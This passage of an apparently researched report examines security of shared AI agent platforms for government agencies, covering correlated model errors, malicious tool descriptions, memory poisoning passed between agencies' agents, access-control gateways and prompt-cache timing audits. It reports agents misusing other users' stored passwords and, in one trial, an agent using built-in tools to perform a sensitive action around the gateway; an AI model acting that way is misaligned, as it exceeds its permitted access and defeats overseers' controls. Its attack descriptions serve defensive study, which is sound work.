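Models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), the source of the 60% figure that Reid and colleagues cite, also found that more accurate models agree more in their errors. The overlap can be larger in a specialized field. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4%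 of the questions at least one model chose the right answer.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. On average, the errors of any two models had a correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If k forecasters have errors of similar size and each pair has correlation r, averaging them is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

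independent forecasters. Three models with r = 0.77 are worth 3/2.54, or about 1.2. Three people with r = 0.2 are worth about 2.1. An agency that checks one company's model against another's therefore gets much less than a real second opinion.

Hostile text also works across models. In *ContextLeak* (2026), researchers used a small Qwen model to build a malicious tool whose description leads an agent to choose it and hand over its conversation. Agents running other models also chose the tool at a high rate. *Sell Me This Stock* replayed financial advice sessions on eight models with manipulated market data, and the models recommended investments that didn't fit the client's risk profile in 65% to 99% of turns. The usual quality scores barely changed. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* reports that all 20 models it tested, from nine families, were vulnerable to contamination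 that lasted across sessions, at rates from 20% to 100%.

It might seem to follow that an agency gains nothing by choosing a different model from its neighbors. So and colleagues' results suggest otherwise. When a password's note named no owner, all seven models misused it at similar rates. When the note ended with a tag naming the owner, the models differed greatly:

| Model | Runs with misuse, no owner named (of 35) | Runs with misuse, owner tag at the end (of 35) |
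|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 28 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 33 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 28 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 15 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 31 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31 | 28 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 30 | 28 |

Agencies spread evenly over these models would see misuse in about 47% of tagged cases. If they all used one model, the rate would be anywhere from 0% to 80%, depending on the model. Sharing a model could therefore lead to either more or less misuse than using a mix. A platform operator with a good testing team could pick the resistant model for everyone, while twenty agencies choosing separately probably wouldn't all pick it. But a model that resists one trick may not resist the next, and text that fools a shared model would work on every agency whose agent reads it. On an open platform like GenAI.mil, an attacker with an account could also practice on the same model that the targets use.

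Agencies that share a model still give their agents different instructions, tools and permissions, so the agents won't always fail together. The hostile text also has to reach each agent, which is why a shared model is more dangerous when the agents also share a memory or tool.

### A poisoned letter, from benefits to tax

Suppose a benefits agency's agent handles a claim with an employer's letter attached. One line in the letter falsely states that payments from this employer are exempt from tax. The agent summarizes the letter and saves the summary in a store that a tax agency's agent also searches. Weeks later, the tax agency's agent prepares an assessment for the same person. It finds the summary and leaves the payments out without ever having read the letter.

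The first agent can save the false line without being told to. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) found that agents readily moved polluted text into long-term memory while routinely saving notes. The summary also makes the lie harder to recognize, because the employer's claim now looks like the benefits agency's own finding. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "memory laundering" for summaries that pass on contamination in a changed form.

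| Point in the chain | Separation | Effect on the false line |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits agent reads the letter | A separate model call, without tools or memory, reads outside documents | Stops a hidden command from using tools directly, but a false fact can still pass into the summary |
| Benefits agent writes the summary | A filter cleans text before saving | Stops it only if the filter recognizes the line as false or out of place |
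| Software saves the summary | Each agency has its own store | Stops it from reaching the tax agency |
| Software saves the summary | A label records that the claim came from an outside letter | Lets it through with a warning |
| Tax agent searches the store | The store checks who owns each note | Stops it, unless the agencies have agreed to share such notes |
| Tax agent reads the summary | The tax agency uses a different model | May stop it, but not dependably |
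| Tax agent acts | Software outside the model checks permissions | Stops a forbidden action, but not a wrong figure in a permitted one |

Giving each agency its own processors, batches and prompt cache wouldn't help at any point, because both agencies use the store as intended. Banning messages between the two agents wouldn't help either, because they never write to each other.

Separate stores protect the tax agency most reliably, although the benefits agency would still have a false summary in its own records. But the agencies presumably share a store because tax officials need some of what benefits officials know. If they keep sharing one, they have to rely on labels and on somebody who checks the labeled claims before using them.

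### What the defenses cost

In the table, the first three rows come from Gupta and colleagues and the other two from So and colleagues.

| Change | Harm, before and after | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Private memory for each agent instead of a shared one | 34.8% → 10.1% of restricted facts exposed | Needed facts gathered fell from 66.4% to 54.3% |
| Strict privacy instruction instead of none, for agents with both kinds of memory and no coordinator | 50.0% → 35.6% of restricted facts exposed | Needed facts gathered fell from 92.6% to 64.3% |
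| A checking program for a single agent's output | 24.8% → about 6% of unsuitable facts passed on | Needed facts gathered fell from 97.0% to 77.9% |
| Retrieval of the user's own notes only | 35 → 0 of 60 runs with misuse | No notes left for 44 to 48 of the 60 tasks |
| Owner's name in the sentence of each note | 92 → 1 of 305 runs with misuse | Three to five fewer successful tasks per model, out of 35 |

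The privacy instruction has the worst trade-off in the table. With it, the agents lost more than a quarter of the needed facts and still exposed over a third of the restricted ones. Naming the owner caused by far the smallest loss, and a change of format may reduce that loss further. So and colleagues found that putting the owner at the start of a password record cut misuse from 31 of 35 runs to 4 for DeepSeek's model and 3 for Claude Sonnet 5. The agents used their own stored passwords as readily as before.

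When the labels were wrong and named the current user as the owner of every record, the two models used someone else's password in 32 and 30 of 35 runs, about as often as with no label. The serving software should therefore set the label from the login rather than have the model infer the owner. USAi receives only an API key, so the agency's own application would have to supply the employee's identity.

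Labels on the origin of text need a similar level of detail. *AgentKernel* (2026) notes that if a system gives a whole session one label, one untrusted page and one secret make everything in the session both untrusted and secret, and most of the memory becomes unusable. Its design labels each item separately. The label also has to stay with the item, since an agent may read a note long after another agent wrote it, as *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) points out.

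Yang and colleagues had a language model rewrite each interaction before it was saved, to remove personal preferences and local conventions. If the model couldn't separate these from the rest, it saved nothing. In Slack this cut contamination from 57% of runs to 6%. On the hospital databases contamination fell only from 71% to 33% and from 60% to 41%, because the filter cleaned the text but not the saved queries. For example, it removed a rounding rule from the note but not from the code, which the agent then copied. Cleaning would therefore suit a chat assistant better than an agent that saves programs or spreadsheets.

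The tradeoffs of limiting communication are harder to measure because few experiments change only that. Gupta and colleagues compared one agent that sees everything with a group in which each agent sees only its own user's data and must ask for the rest. Averaged over eight models, the rate of passing on unsuitable facts fell from 36.8% with the single agent to 26.4% with a coordinator and 19.0% when agents wrote to each other directly. But the groups also found fewer of the needed facts. Claude Fable 5.1, the model that gathered the most, found 98.7% as a single agent, 82.9% with a coordinator and 67.5% with direct messages. Most of the difference probably comes from dividing the data rather than from the message routes. The defense in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* leaves the links between agents in place and adapts to how far unsupported claims are spreading. It kept the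 reproduction number below 1 in every network tested.

Separation can also fail through an ordinary programming error. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a live memory service in which agents belong to groups with different reading rights. Any of a customer's agents could fetch a note if it had the note's identifier, because the service checked the customer but not the agent or its group. The operator fixed the fault the next day. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026) reports a similar omission in AgentMemory, a memory program that failed tests of isolation between users.

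### How closely simulated offices resemble real ones

The absolute rates in these experiments are a poor guide to what an agency would see. In one experiment, So and colleagues gave the agent only a wrong password, and AppWorld offers no way to ask the user for the right one. A real service might also block the login by requiring a second proof of identity. Yang and colleagues used one model from 2024 and wrote the troublesome habits themselves. Comparisons within an experiment should be more reliable, since the same artificial conditions apply with and without the defense.

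Other simplifications make the simulated offices safer than real ones. In Gupta and colleagues' benchmark, users never lie or pursue conflicting goals, and the memory covers only one task, so private facts can't accumulate over months. The data arrives ready-made instead of through e-mail and meetings. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) also notes that the agents in an earlier, smaller version of the benchmark called no tools. Longer use could increase the risk. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026), which tested 26 models serving several users at once, found that privacy violations increased as conversations went on.

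The benchmark's labels are themselves open to dispute. Gupta and colleagues asked people to judge who should have access to each fact, and the answers matched the labels in 80.6% of cases. An agency would have to settle many such disagreements before it could tell an agent whom to exclude.

There is little evidence from less controlled settings. Patlan and colleagues showed that attacks work on two real products, but in groups they had set up themselves. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* cites *Agents of Chaos*, a study of agents in a live laboratory, where harmful content or practices spread between agents and several other failures occurred. These cases show that such spread can happen outside a scripted test, but they are not enough to estimate how often it would happen in an agency with thousands of staff and its own login system.

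## Access controls proposed for shared layers, and how they were tested

Separate memories and owner labels limit the text an agent finds, but they don't help when the agent's account has more rights than the person it serves, which seems to be common. According to figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), 21.9% of organizations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. In *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025) point out that when a whole organization uses one token, one compromised computer exposes everybody's access, and replacing the token means changing every user's settings.

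### One file, requested in two ways

Suppose a benefits agency has 60,000 case files and one agent that all its caseworkers share. The agent reaches the records system through a service account. Such an account belongs to a program instead of a person, and this one can open and edit every file. One caseworker is responsible for 140 of the files.

If a user asks the agent to summarize file 2217, which is hers, the agent sends a request to the records system, which checks that the service account may read the file and returns it. The same thing happens if she asks for file 8830, which belongs to her neighbor. The request doesn't identify her, so the records system can't deny her access, and its log names only the service account. This is another case of the confused deputy problem, and it exposes the 60,000 files that the service account can read. It can happen even when the user is honest,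 because a hidden line in a claimant's letter could also ask the agent for file 8830.

Delegated authority is permission that a user passes to an agent for a task, limited in scope and time. Under this arrangement, the agent can do only what three sets of rights all permit:

allowed = user's rights ∩ agent's rights ∩ task's rights

| | Caseworker | Agent | Task: summarize file 2217 | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
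| Files | The 140 files in her caseload | All 60,000 case files | File 2217 | File 2217 |
| Actions | Read, edit, approve payments | Read, edit | Read | Read |
| Kinds of data | Personal, financial, medical | Personal, financial | Personal, financial, medical | Personal, financial |

A request for file 8830 now fails because the caseworker is not allowed to access it. A hidden instruction to edit file 2217 fails because the task allows only reading. The caseworker is allowed to read medical notes but the agent is not, so she has to open them herself.

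The records system can apply this rule only if it can identify both the user and the agent. In the token exchange that Otsuka and colleagues describe, the agent presents its own credential and the user's token to an authorization server, which returns a new token that names the user and the agent separately. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) lists further limits that a delegation can carry: an expiry time, conditions such as a region, approval by several people, and a maximum number of times that agents may pass the authority on.

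The task's rights are the hardest to specify. The user's rights are already in a staff directory, but somebody has to derive the task's permissions from a request in ordinary language, and a model that has read a hostile letter is a poor choice to do that. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys some systems that derive the permissions only from text the operator has marked as trusted, and others that work out which permissions the agent's proposed plan needs. The plan matters because different ways of doing the same task can need different permissions. The agent could summarize a file on the agency's own computers or send it to an outside service, and only the second plan needs permission to disclose the file.

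### aiAuthZ: signed requests checked on another machine

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) assumes that an attacker can give the model any text, replay old messages and try to take over another user's session. Its protection depends on the gateway's machine and the users' secret keys staying safe. The agent has no credentials for the gateway's machine, so a deceived agent can't rewrite the rules.

When the caseworker sends a message, her software signs it with an HMAC, a short code that only someone with the secret key can compute:

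tag = HMAC(key; user, session, hash of the text, nonce, time)

The nonce is a random number used only once. The gateway recomputes the tag, checks that the time is within 300 seconds (by default) of its own clock, and rejects any nonce it has already received, so an attacker can't reuse a copied message. The first valid message ties the session to the caseworker, and every later tool call must name her most recent valid message. A claim in a letter that her supervisor approved something isn't enough, because it lacks the supervisor's signature.

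The gateway then checks whether her role is allowed to use the tool, whether the file, web address or recipient is permitted, and whether she has exceeded a rate limit. It records each decision in a log where every entry includes a hash of the one before, so altering an entry later breaks the chain of hashes.

This protects against outsiders and other users better than against the platform's operator, because the gateway has a copy of the caseworker's key and could sign a message in her name. Kodathala concedes that the log is therefore not proof to an outsider who distrusts the operator, and suggests signatures made with a private key that only the user holds. An agency on another organization's platform would probably want that version, though it would require managing the keys and make checking somewhat slower.

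### KedgeFlow: permission for one exact action

Even when a message is signed, the agent can still do anything the caseworker is allowed to do. *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) assumes that the attacker controls everything the agent proposes and can reuse any permission the agent has received. It trusts the people who set policy, the service that issues permissions, the gateway, the shared record of used permissions and the relevant checks at the target.

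Their own example is an agent that takes a server out of service, but the method would also suit a claimant's request to have benefits paid into a new bank account:

1. The agent proposes to change the account on file 2217 to account A, provided that the file is still at version 12.
2. An admission service checks the proposal against policy and independent evidence, such as a reviewer's approval. It ignores any approval that appears in the agent's own text.
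3. An issuing service signs a grant for this file, account and version, to be used once.
4. The gateway compares the agent's request with the grant and marks the grant as used in a single indivisible step. It then obtains a credential that works only for the records system.
5. The gateway checks that the policy hasn't changed and sends the request. The records system makes the change only if the file is still at version 12.

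If the agent substitutes account B, the comparison in step 4 fails. If two sessions present the grant at the same moment, only one can claim it. If a reply is lost, the gateway can't determine whether the change took effect, so it records the outcome as unknown and leaves the grant used up. This rules out an accidental second payment, but someone may have to sort out an unfinished one.

### Bounded Agents: rights that shrink along a chain

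The caseworker's agent may also hand part of the job to another agent. In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) assumes that an attacker fully controls one agent or tool in such a chain, but not the service that checks actions, its log or its keys.

Each session starts with a signed list of permitted resources R, actions A and kinds of data D, together with forbidden combinations of actions X. Whenever one agent delegates to another, the checking service combines the first agent's list with the second agent's usual role:

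(R₁, A₁, D₁, X₁) ⊓ (R₂, A₂, D₂, X₂) = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

When one agent delegates a task to another, it can withhold permissions or add prohibitions, but it can't grant permissions it lacks or lift existing prohibitions. If the caseworker's agent has permission to read one letter and delegates its translation, the translation agent can at most read that letter, even if its role normally includes sending e-mail.

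The session also has a budget for potential damage, and every resource has a score between 0 and 1. If the ceiling is 0.6 and the session has already used 0.4, no later agent can access a resource that scores above 0.2. Each new agent inherits the amount already used, so starting another agent doesn't reset the budget. Muruaga proves that under these rules the set of reachable resources never grows from one agent to the next. The set may stay the same, though, so how well the theorem guarantees containment depends on how strictly the roles limit access.

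Every action then has to pass six checks:

- The acting agent has a verified identity in the chain.
- The action is within its permissions and budget, and completes no forbidden combination.
- The request belongs to this session and hasn't come from another one.
- An action with a high impact score has a person's single-use approval for those exact details.
- The log is available to record it.
- The action fits the task that the user declared at the start.

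### What the tests measured

| | aiAuthZ | KedgeFlow | Bounded Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main tests | 15 models on 8 attack scenarios; 2 models on 20 banking task-and-attack pairs per condition | 12 scripted cases; 6,560 attempts to claim 82 single-use permissions | 3,154 test instances, mostly from three public benchmarks |
| Attacks that succeed without the design | 0–75% of scenarios, depending on the model | Not measured | 75–100% for sending data out in simulated office, bank, travel and chat tasks |
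| Attacks that succeed with it | 0% | No rate for attacks on a model | 0% for sending data out; 4.0% for destruction; 12.1% for manipulation |
| Loss of legitimate work | Completed banking tasks fell from 100% to 80% | Not measured | Completed tasks fell by 8.6 or 13.9 percentage points |
| Time per decision | At most 0.03 ms | Not measured | 0.05 ms at the median, 0.24 ms at the 99th percentile |

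None of the three papers reports a false-refusal rate, the share of legitimate actions that the controls block. The drop in completed tasks is the closest substitute.

aiAuthZ's 0% follows almost directly from the setup. In the eight scenarios, the caller was never the owner and the dangerous tools were for owners only, so a working rule was bound to stop every attempt. Kodathala acknowledges this and points instead to the uniform result across models that behaved very differently on their own. Claude Fable 5 refused all eight attacks, Claude Opus 4.8 refused four, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash refused three each. (A model failed a scenario if it made the dangerous call in even one of five runs.) The experiment is therefore better evidence against relying on the model's refusal than for this particular gateway.

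A second test shows more clearly what the signatures add. It used nine cases based on *Agents of Chaos*, the study of agents in a live laboratory, and the full design blocked them all. A version that checked the details of each call but not the sender blocked four, because in the other five the attacker posed as someone entitled to use the tool. Kodathala also wrote the reduced version, so the test shows the value of one component but not how the design compares with rival products.

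The signatures made no difference in the banking test, where the user and the hidden instruction shared one identity. The protection there came from a list of known payees, which blocked seven calls that would have served the attacker and one legitimate payment to a new payee. That refusal lowered the completion rate by 20 points, so the test can have included only about five distinct tasks, far too few to estimate how often the list would block legitimate payments at a real agency. Even without the gateway, the attacks did not fully succeed against either model.

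In tests of KedgeFlow, groups of 32 or 128 claimants tried to claim the same permission at once, and exactly one succeeded each time. When 32 gateway calls raced each other, the target changed only once. He and Yu also gave the system a deliberately lax policy, and a harmful action went through with a valid grant. The tests involved no language model and ran on one workstation with an imitation target. The results support the claim that the software counts permissions correctly, but they don't show how often it would stop an attack on a working agent or delay a caseworker.

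The tests of Bounded Agents are the most informative about attacks. Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one, so the results depend little on how easily the model could be manipulated. In one benchmark, all 544 attempts at data theft failed because stealing data takes at least two actions and the rules forbade that combination. But 60.4% of 510 attacks that needed only one harmful action succeeded, because the agent's permissions allowed that action.

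Under the strict setting, the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 68.8% to 50.0% in banking but only from 59.8% to 55.7% in travel booking. The smaller average loss of 8.6 points depends on a person approving every high-impact request that passes the other checks. The experiment simulated these approvals, so it didn't measure how long they take or how often people click "yes" out of habit.

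Delay is no reason to avoid these checks. The model calls in Kodathala's tests took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds, tens of thousands of times longer than an access decision. Both papers timed only the local check, and a gateway on another machine adds a network trip. But Kodathala cites a similar system with a cloud registry where the median decision took 53 milliseconds, which would still be hard for a user to notice.

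Each design's inventors ran their own tests, and none reports results from a working office. Muruaga compared Bounded Agents with Progent, an older system that checks each tool call against a policy. Both stopped all the attacks, and agents completed almost the same share of tasks with either one in the two domains the comparison covered in detail. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having a well-written policy outside the model, whichever design enforces it.

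### Which documents the agent may find

The three designs control whether an action may happen, but one permitted search of a shared index can return text from thousands of documents with different permitted readers. Attribute-based access control, the usual way to determine who may see each passage, compares a person's attributes, such as team and clearance, with labels on the document.

The software can check permissions before or after the search. Suppose a caseworker may read 5% of the passages in an index, and the software fetches the ten closest matches, then removes those she may not see. If her permissions are unrelated to relevance, half a passage remains on average, and the chance that none remain is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Fetching 200 passages would leave about ten, but it would also bring about 190 forbidden ones into the filtering software. A short list can also reveal information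 by suggesting that closer matches exist in files she can't open.

Filtering first avoids both problems by searching only the 5%. But the labels in the index are copies, which can be out of date. If the caseworker changed teams this morning, the index may still list her under the old one. Zhou and Zhang warn of a similar fault, in which a stored result remains available after the user has lost access to the source. It is safer to filter by the labels before the search, then check the user's access to the few remaining passages in the original records system. Both checks have to happen before any text reaches the model, because the model can't reliably withhold something in its prompt.

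If twenty agencies share one labeled index, a query that leaves out the filter searches every agency's documents. With a separate index for each agency, the same mistake exposes an agency's documents only to its own staff. But a policy manual that all twenty agencies use must then be copied into every index, and a withdrawn page must be deleted from every copy. A sensible compromise would be a separate index for each agency, with labels inside it for individual employees, and a common index for material that everyone may read.

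Databases need narrower tools as well as labels. Errico and colleagues give the example of a database tool that accepts any query the model writes. A gateway can detect that the agent is submitting a query, but it would have to interpret the query to determine what data will come back. If the tool only returns the revenue for a given month, the gateway has much less to interpret. They also note that many servers offer all-or-nothing access, so a finance team and an engineering team get the same data even if each should see only part of it.

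Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent allowed to open a document might still lack permission to send it to an outside processor or another agent. For the caseworker, this means the label on file 2217 must also carry over to the summary.

### Models trained on mixed data

None of these filters works on a model that has been fine-tuned, or trained further, on an organization's own documents. Each training example slightly changes many of the model's numbers, and later examples change them again. Once training ends, no part of the model corresponds to file 8830, so there is nothing to attach that file's permissions to. The model may repeat a passage from the file to anyone who asks the right question.

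The cautious rule is to treat the whole model as if it were the training documents:

permitted users = readers of document 1 ∩ readers of document 2 ∩ ...

The rule quickly becomes impractical. If 3,000 employees may read benefit files and 200 may read fraud files, at most 200 people may use a model trained on both, and perhaps far fewer if the groups hardly overlap. An operator could instead train a separate adapter for each collection. An adapter is a small set of extra numbers that the engine adds to a common base model when it loads a request. The gateway would check the user's rights before choosing an adapter. But a user who needs several collections at once needs an adapter trained on that combination, and covering every combination of five collections would take 31 adapters.

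Withdrawing a document is also harder after fine-tuning than with retrieval, because removing its influence from a model generally means retraining without it, while deleting it from an index takes moments. It therefore seems better to fine-tune a shared platform only on material that every user may read, such as forms and house style, and to leave restricted files to retrieval, where a permission check remains possible. A filter on the model's answers might catch some verbatim copying, but to prevent leaks it would also have to recognize every paraphrase of every restricted fact.

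### A gateway that everything depends on

The designs move trust from many agents to one gateway. If the gateway stops working, so does every agent behind it, and the more credentials it holds, the more an attacker can steal. Otsuka and colleagues raise the same concern about MCP servers that put many tools behind one login.

Kodathala, one of the inventors, acknowledges that a fully compromised gateway defeats the design. He argues for keeping the secrets there because the alternative is to leave them on the agents' own machines, where hostile text is more likely to reach them. He and Yu limit what a thief could steal by exchanging the caller's credential for one that works only on the target system. This helps if somebody intercepts a credential in transit, but someone who controls both the gateway and the service that issues grants can request new ones.

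An operator can run several copies of a gateway to keep it available, but the copies need a shared record of what they have already handled. If each copy of aiAuthZ keeps its own list of used nonces, an attacker can replay a message to a second copy, which will accept it. KedgeFlow also needs a shared record of used grants, which He and Yu kept on three database processes, all on one computer. They didn't test what happens after a crash. When the record is unavailable, the gateway refuses new actions. Bounded Agents also refuses everything if its log is down. Refusing is the safe choice for a bank transfer, but a benefits office might have to stop paying claimants if a full disk took the log down.

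The gateway also has to be the only route to sensitive actions. In one of Kodathala's trials, the agent still had its built-in tools for running commands and reading files, and it used them to perform the sensitive action without going through the gateway. He recommends checking for such tools automatically, putting the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway, and keeping all secrets off the agent's machine. The last measure is the strongest because an undetected tool can't do much without credentials, but it also gathers the credentials in one place. An agency could reduce this concentration by giving each tenant its own credential store and gateway process, though it would lose some of the savings expected from sharing.

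### Permitted steps, forbidden result

A gateway that considers each call alone will let a caseworker read a case file and send an e-mail, because both are ordinary parts of the job. Together, the two calls can deliver the file to a stranger, and Kodathala lists this among aiAuthZ's limits. KedgeFlow has a related problem. In an example from He and Yu, a service needs two of its three servers running. Two agents can each get valid permission to switch off a different server, and the service fails when both do.

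Bounded Agents proposes a control that records which kinds of action have occurred in a session and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden combination. If a harmful result requires actions a and b, and the rules forbid the pair, the control refuses whichever comes second. This guarantee depends on someone having listed the pair. When Muruaga removed a single pair from the rules, the rate of successful data theft across the 544 cases rose from 0% to 39.9%.

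A complete list of forbidden action combinations is hard to write. Eight kinds of action form 28 pairs, which a team could review in an afternoon. But an attacker can also copy a file into a new document and send that document to a colleague's agent. Catching this requires a rule about three actions in order, and eight kinds of action form 336 such sequences, even if none repeats within a sequence. Muruaga's office tests used seven forbidden pairs and eight longer sequences, chosen by judgment.

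The rules also block some legitimate work. The caseworker has to read a file before she can write to the claimant about it. Muruaga therefore allows a ban on a pair of actions to be lifted before the session begins, based on the declared task. This exception seems unavoidable, but it removes the protection from exactly those sessions in which an agent both reads files and writes to outsiders.

A more serious gap for shared layers is that the memory of past actions ends with the session. In Muruaga's tests, an attacker who read the data in one session and sent it in another was not stopped. In the earlier example, the tax agency's agent worked weeks after the benefits agency's agent and in a different organization, so no session-based rule would connect them. A platform-wide history could connect them, but it would also record what every agency's agents had done.

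*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and identified two main unsolved problems. One is setting limits on combined actions, and the other is enforcement at the moment an agent calls a tool, which gateways are meant to provide.

### A valid identity and a corrupted intention

Suppose the letter on file 2217 is a forgery that asks the agency to pay benefits into the forger's account, and the caseworker asks her agent to deal with it. Her identity is genuine, she is authorized to change payment details, and handling the letter is the declared task. Every identity check therefore succeeds, and the agency pays the benefits to the forger.

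Otsuka and colleagues make the general point that current methods authenticate an agent's token or certificate, but not the instructions or reasoning behind its next action. The inventors of the three designs don't dispute this. He and Yu state that an authenticated agent can still be malicious, and Kodathala says that only the limits on the user's own actions restrain an injected instruction that runs under her name. They all say that their designs limit the damage, not that they prevent the deception. In this case, the limits greatly help the agency because the forger can't open 60,000 files, but they don't help the claimant whose benefits the forger can still redirect.

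Muruaga's check against the declared task goes a little further, but it works with broad categories. Of 18 attacks that got past all the controls in simulated office, bank, travel and chat tasks, 14 did so because the harmful action was in the same category as the legitimate one. Twelve of those 14 created a calendar event when the user's task also involved writing something. In the tests, the system inferred the user's intention partly from keywords, which can't distinguish a real bank account from a forged one.

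Surapani and colleagues suggest checking where the idea for an action came from as well as who is carrying it out. The gateway would keep one record of who delegated authority to whom and another of which text led to the proposed action, so it could detect that the new account number appears only in an outside letter. Zhou and Zhang draw the same distinction between information that may inform a decision and a source entitled to authorize one. The agent may use the letter to learn what the claimant supposedly wants, but not as approval for the change.

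Somebody still has to approve the change of account number. A grant for that exact change would help because a reviewer could see the old and new numbers, call the claimant and know that the agent can't alter the details afterwards. But the protection comes from the call, and an agency that makes its staff approve hundreds of these changes a day shouldn't count on them to make it each time.

### Standards for agent identity in late 2026

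Agents that work across several platforms need a common format for these permissions, and the available standards cover only the easier parts. A format specific to one gateway could work if every agency used that gateway.

| Task | Standard or draft | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prove which program is running | SPIFFE and WIMSE, which give a program a short-lived certificate | Ready for use; the payments company Block runs them in production with OAuth |
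| Let one program act for one user | OAuth 2.0 | Works for a single step |
| Connect an agent to tools | MCP with OAuth 2.1 | Identifies the caller, but offers no separate check for each tool |
| Introduce agents to each other | A2A's signed "agent cards" | Protects the card from alteration, but the agent's operator writes the claims on it |
| Trace authority through several agents | AIMS, an early internet draft | No production-ready standard as of April |

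The assessments come from an April 2026 survey of the field by Otsuka and colleagues. At that time, the AIMS draft's security considerations section contained only a note that it was still to be written. In February, the US standards agency NIST had published a concept paper that listed agent authentication, authorization and records of responsibility among its main concerns but gave no guidance on implementing them.

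Some of this may have changed since, but little had changed overall by November. Zhou and Zhang still described MCP and A2A then as standardizing how endpoints authenticate and what broad scopes they receive, and attributed control over individual operations to research systems. KedgeFlow's message format is one candidate for this finer control, but its inventors haven't yet shown two independent implementations working together.

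This gap matters most between agencies. If a benefits agency's agent asks a tax agency's agent for a record, the tax agency can check the calling program's certificate, but it has no standard way to verify that a caseworker started the request or that her permissions shrank at each step. Otsuka and colleagues add that the two systems may not describe permissions in comparable terms. One might grant "case read" and the other "taxpayer basic", and a program can't determine which is narrower until officials from both agencies agree on what the terms mean.

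## What audits and incidents show about services in use

Most of the attacks described so far ran on machines that the researchers controlled. Outsiders can also audit a service that already has paying customers by opening two accounts, one as attacker and one as victim, and checking whether any information passes between them. The audit shows what the operator's settings allowed on the day of the test. Incident reports add failures that occurred outside tests, but they often contain only what the affected company chose to publish.

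### The audit of prompt caches

In September and early October 2024, Gu, Li and colleagues audited 17 companies that sell access to models. They published the results in February 2025 in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*. Cached prompts get faster answers, so the researchers tested whether a prompt from one account sped up answers to another account.

The researchers tried to produce a cache hit by having the victim account send a prompt of 5,000 random letters, then having the attacker account send one with the same first 4,750 letters and a different ending. They produced a miss by having an account send 5,000 new random letters. Two independently generated prompts have less than a one in 10²⁵ chance of sharing even their first 15 letters, so a stranger's prompt can't cause a hit by accident. The researchers measured the time to the first token 250 times for each procedure,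 in random order.

If the accounts don't share a cache, both sets of times follow the same distribution. The researchers checked this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap D between the shares of answers that have arrived by the same moment. For example, if 70% of the attempted hits but only 20% of the misses have arrived after 0.3 seconds, D is at least 0.5. With 250 times in each set, the chance of a gap that large without a shared cache is roughly

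p ≈ e^(−250 × D²)

which for D = 0.5 is less than one in 10²⁷. Gu and colleagues reported a shared cache only if p was below 10⁻⁸, which takes a gap of about 0.27, and they set a stricter limit when they tested a service in several ways. At that threshold, even 100 tests of services without caching would together have only a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm. For the chat models, the most expensive test cost $8.44.

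They then repeated the test, first with a single user, then with two users in the same organization, and finally with two unrelated customers.

| Level of sharing | Whose earlier prompts can cause a hit | Services at this level in autumn 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| User | Only the user's own | DeepSeek |
| Organization | Those of anyone in the same customer organization | Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku; OpenAI's GPT-4o mini |
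| Everyone | Any customer's | One embedding model at OpenAI and at Microsoft's Azure; Llama models at Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, Perplexity and Replicate |

Seven of the 17 companies therefore shared at least one cache among all their customers. The embedding model, which turns text into vectors, is the kind an agency uses to index its documents. The results for Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini matched what Anthropic and OpenAI had published about their caches, which is some evidence that the test works.

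The attacker could often, but not always, tell a cache hit from a miss. Gu and colleagues measured this with average precision, which is 1 when an attacker picks out the hits perfectly. It was about 0.8 for most services and 1.00 for Replicate, and it fell toward chance as prompts got shorter. The attacker could detect the embedding model's cache only after the victim had sent the same prompt 25 times. OpenAI and Azure may have spread requests over several servers with separate caches.

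Gu and colleagues couldn't rebuild a prompt word by word on any of these services, because they couldn't reliably detect one additional cached token and a single wrong guess ruins every guess after it. Wu and colleagues later rebuilt prompts, but on a single local server with little other traffic.

A negative result in this audit is weaker evidence than a positive one. DeepSeek had a cache and reported cache hits in each answer, but the timing test didn't detect it. The test also detected no caching in the Amazon and Google models tested, which may have had no cache or one that timing didn't reveal. USAi now documents caching for every model it gets from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so an agency can't use the 2024 results to determine whether its cache is separate today.

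The researchers reported their findings to the affected companies in October 2024 and gave them 60 days before publication. To their knowledge, at least five made changes, such as ending the sharing between organizations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI had fixed its embedding model before the paper came out.

### Gateways that merge their customers

In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested whether customers of OpenRouter, a commercial gateway to many providers' models, share a cache when OpenRouter uses its own account with the provider. The tests ran between November 12 and December 8, 2025, and again used 250 pairs of random prompts per setup. Fahey used response times and the cached-token counts that some providers include in their answers.

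| Provider | Two accounts, directly | Two accounts through OpenRouter's own credentials | Two accounts through OpenRouter, each with its own provider credential |
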